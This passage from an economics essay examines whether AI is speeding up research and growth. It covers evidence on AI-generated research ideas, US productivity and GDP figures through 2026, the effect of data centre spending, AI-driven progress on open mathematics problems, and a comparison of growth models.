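Better decisions could also ease the shortage of computing for experiments. With σ near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's estimate, acceleration stops only if AI gets no better at learning from a given amount of computing. If AI keeps learning more from each experiment, the same chips can support more and more research. But Anthropic's comparison doesn't measure how much computing better decisions would save.

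The evidence on AI's research ideas is mixed. In a 2025 study reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues, Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. But when Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt four research projects on its own, they found weaknesses in its execution and in its taste, meaning its sense of what is worth pursuing.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests show similar unevenness. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems. An optimisation problem comes with a score, so a model can tell whether a change has helped, whereas researchers can't score a new research idea until they have tried it.

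Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will make steady progress on what benchmarks measure but remain weaker at major breakthroughs, such as finding ways for models to learn efficiently in new environments. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People may therefore remain useful for choosing which questions to study long after AI has become better at designing the experiments to answer them.

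## What science and national statistics show so far, 2023 to 2026

Faster progress inside AI companies changes economic growth only if it helps scientists in other fields find more ideas or workers elsewhere produce more per hour. By the end of 2026, AI had clearly sped up mathematics. Its effect on the laboratory sciences was harder to judge, and its effect on national productivity was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

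### American output and productivity

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in three years, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The government raised its first estimate of 3.4% after finding more consumer spending and more business investment, mostly in AI. But quarterly growth varies widely. Brown (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

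Output per hour is closer to what growth models predict. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 but was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported 2.2% for the year to the second quarter. These figures predate the upward revision to GDP, which might raise the 2.1% to about 2.4%.

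US productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain most of this apparent acceleration, because it started well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

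Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, originally wrote that the gains economists find in studies of individual workers and firms were not yet visible in national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those figures, he decided that the gains were visible. Year-over-year productivity growth has not sped up since then and has stayed close to its average, though AI may still be contributing.

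### Spending on data centres

Building data centres raises GDP before the machines inside do any useful work. The increase is smaller than the amount spent, because GDP includes investment in imported equipment but then subtracts the imports. If a data centre costs $100 million and $75 million of that goes on imported equipment, building it adds $25 million to GDP.

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate the AI boom's total effect on GDP. He put spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. He found that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the extra household spending from higher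 share prices brought the total to 0.6%.

Furman's figures are level effects. A gain of 0.3% since mid-2024 adds a little over a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year. The consultancy Capital Economics made a higher estimate, which CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports. It found that AI investment added about 0.3 points to growth in 2025, and it expected about the same in 2026. Furman's estimate may be lower partly because his model lets interest rates rise in response to the boom, which reduces other investment. (CBS News also says that AI-related spending made up roughly 20% of American GDP. It almost certainly means 20% of GDP growth.)

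Spending of this kind adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so if it stays at 2.5% of GDP, its direct contribution falls to zero. Furman calculated that if the boom and the share-price gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. In the growth models, data centres matter because of the work their machines do later. Furman left that work out of his calculation, although he believes a small productivity gain is starting to appear.

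### Gains from using AI

If AI is making workers more productive, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that can use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note from July, compares three groups of industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, than in less exposed industries such as construction and transport. But this was also true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened since. Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national average, because a recession or a change in energy prices affects all three groups, though not always equally.

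In experiments, AI has repeatedly made people faster at particular tasks. Soto and colleagues point out that a company may gain much less, because the rest of its production process stays the same. If a programmer writes code 10% faster but the code then waits for a security review, customers get it only slightly sooner.

Researchers at the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks and their colleagues surveyed American executives and found that AI adoption was already widespread, but many firms used it very little (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*). Executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. They expected further gains, especially in finance and high-skill services. The gains came mostly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. This is some evidence that Acemoglu's calculation,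 which covers only cost savings on existing tasks, leaves out part of what companies gain from AI.

Official statistics could miss some gains. Statisticians often infer the output of service firms from their revenue, so if an accountant halves her fees for the same work and no price index records the cut, her measured output halves too. Statisticians may also attribute AI's contribution to extra capital rather than TFP. A flat TFP figure therefore does not rule out AK-type growth, which comes entirely from extra capital.

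### Proofs and experiments

Progress on open problems in mathematics has accelerated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and at least 68 times the earlier yearly rate. One was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

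OpenAI announced in October that its AI agents had solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. Once a system can do this, another attempt costs very little compared with a mathematician's salary.

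We can't tell from these counts how long the surge will last. In the earlier example of a tenfold jump in researchers, progress also surged at first, then slowed as the remaining ideas got harder to find. Mathematicians would see the same initial surge if AI had solved only the problems within its reach.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists about their use of AI. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

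Suppose every researcher worked a 40-hour week and used the seven hours saved for more research of the same kind. Research effort would rise by 21%. With returns to research, r, at 0.32, technology would at first grow by about 1.6% a year instead of 1.3%, and would end up 6% better than without AI. So even if every researcher really saved this much time, the effect would be hard to find in national statistics. The scientists may also have overestimated the time they saved, as Cunningham and colleagues suspected Anthropic's engineers had.

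The growing backlogs may explain why other sciences have not followed mathematics. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), a talk based on this work, compares drugs, chips and software. AI can search billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. It can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months, but someone must then manufacture the chip and test its reliability. Software can be tested digitally, so AI can repeat all four stages thousands of times without a physical test.

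Mathematics is even more favourable to AI, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language. If checking a proof takes 1% of the time needed to find it, a machine that finds proofs instantly makes the whole process about 100 times faster. By comparison, if finding a drug candidate takes five years and testing it takes ten, a machine that finds candidates instantly only cuts the total from 15 years to ten.

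Agrawal and colleagues write research productivity as the product of four terms, one for each stage. This formula conflicts with what they say about bottlenecks, because it implies that making one stage ten times better always makes the total ten times better, however slow the other stages are. Their description of clinical trials implies a σ below 1, as in Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory.

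They also assumed that AI would struggle to match human judgement for around ten years. That already looks too cautious in mathematics. For experimental work, they seem right to emphasise the slowest stage, which suggests that laboratories, test subjects and time become scarce once thinking is abundant. A larger backlog of hypotheses still has some value, because scientists who can test only ten may do better choosing from a hundred than from twenty. Some laboratories may also be testing more ideas than before, but adding new ones even faster.

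Slow testing matters most for chips, because they accounted for about two thirds of the feedback behind Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold. Even if AI automated much of chip design, it might not shorten the time between chip generations very much.

Even in mathematics, the stage where people work to understand the results is slow. Many of OpenAI's papers are over 100 pages long, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what is new in them. Fields Medal winners warned in September that solving famous problems as a benchmark could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

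Making mathematics free would do little for growth by itself. Benjamin Jones's formula implies that if mathematics made up 1% of all research spending and σ were 0.5, making it free would speed up research as a whole by only 2%. The surge is better evidence of what machines can do in a field that needs no physical tests than of a coming rise in national output.

### From ideas to output

More ideas may also fail to raise growth if they do not spread. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, bases this argument on the study by Fort and colleagues. They followed American businesses for more than four decades and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that new ideas still help the firms that have them grow. But firms' growth has slowed for reasons that affect all of them, whether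 or not they innovate.

EIG suggests several possible causes, including slower copying of the best firms' methods, fewer new companies as the workforce grows more slowly, and large firms that use political connections to hold back competitors. Fort and colleagues did not test these explanations. If the researchers are right about the slowdown, a large increase in ideas from AI would help individual firms, but much of the gain would take a long time to reach the rest of the economy.

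### How fast machine labour is multiplying

In semi-endogenous theory, the growth of research effort matters more than its size. The nearest measure for machines is the stock of AI computing, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, or quadrupled every 14. According to EIG, the share of inventors in the American workforce quadrupled over the 40 years from 1980 to 2020, which works out to about 3.5% growth a year.

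Computing power is an imperfect measure of labour. AI companies use much of it to train models and serve customers, and a newer model may need more of it for each task. But more efficient software lets the same chips do more work every year.

An example shows why such fast growth could go unnoticed. Suppose that machines can fully replace researchers, that they did work equal to 1% of all human research in 2023, and that this work then grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with AI computing. It would equal 35% of human research in 2026 and exceed it in 2027. With r at 0.32, technology growth would rise from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.7% in 2026, 2.7% in 2027 and 5.5% in 2028. Starting at 0.1% instead would delay this path by about two years.

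Weak links would slow this down, because the example assumes that machines can also do the experiments. But the example's prediction can be tested against statistics. If AI computing keeps growing at this rate and technology growth is still 1.3% a year in the early 2030s, then either machines do not replace researchers as the example assumes, or most of the computing is used for something other than research.

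### Why flat growth fits several models

The table shows how much the yearly growth rate would rise under several of the earlier models and examples, three and ten years after AI's effects begin. The explosive equation starts from 2% growth, and the figures for Jones and Tonetti assume a steady rise between their published dates.

| Model or example | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
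| Steady automation at an unchanged rate (Aghion and colleagues) | 0 points | 0 points |
| Explosive equation, ε = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Automation at its past rate (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cost savings on existing tasks (Acemoglu) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Explosive equation, ε = 1 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Cost savings, higher estimate (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Research effort multiplied by ten overnight | about 5 | about 2 |

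After three years, nobody could tell the models in the first five rows apart, even though growth never speeds up in one of them and output becomes infinite after 50 years in another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a revision five times as large as the effect in the fifth row.

A gain of 0.7 points should be visible in the statistics within several years, unless something else is slowing growth. Rising schooling used to add about half a point a year by Charles Jones's accounting, but schooling has almost stopped rising. AI may be replacing some of this lost growth, in which case it is contributing even if the growth rate is constant. The statistics rule out a sudden tenfold rise in effective research across the whole economy since 2023.

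Because the growth rate provides so little evidence, expectations depend mostly on which obstacles people think matter. Oettl finds that AI experts expect a much larger effect than economists do. He thinks this is because economists pay more attention to what must change alongside the technology, such as workers' skills, the organisation of firms and physical testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, a tenfold acceleration. Agrawal and colleagues would already call a rise in economy-wide growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.
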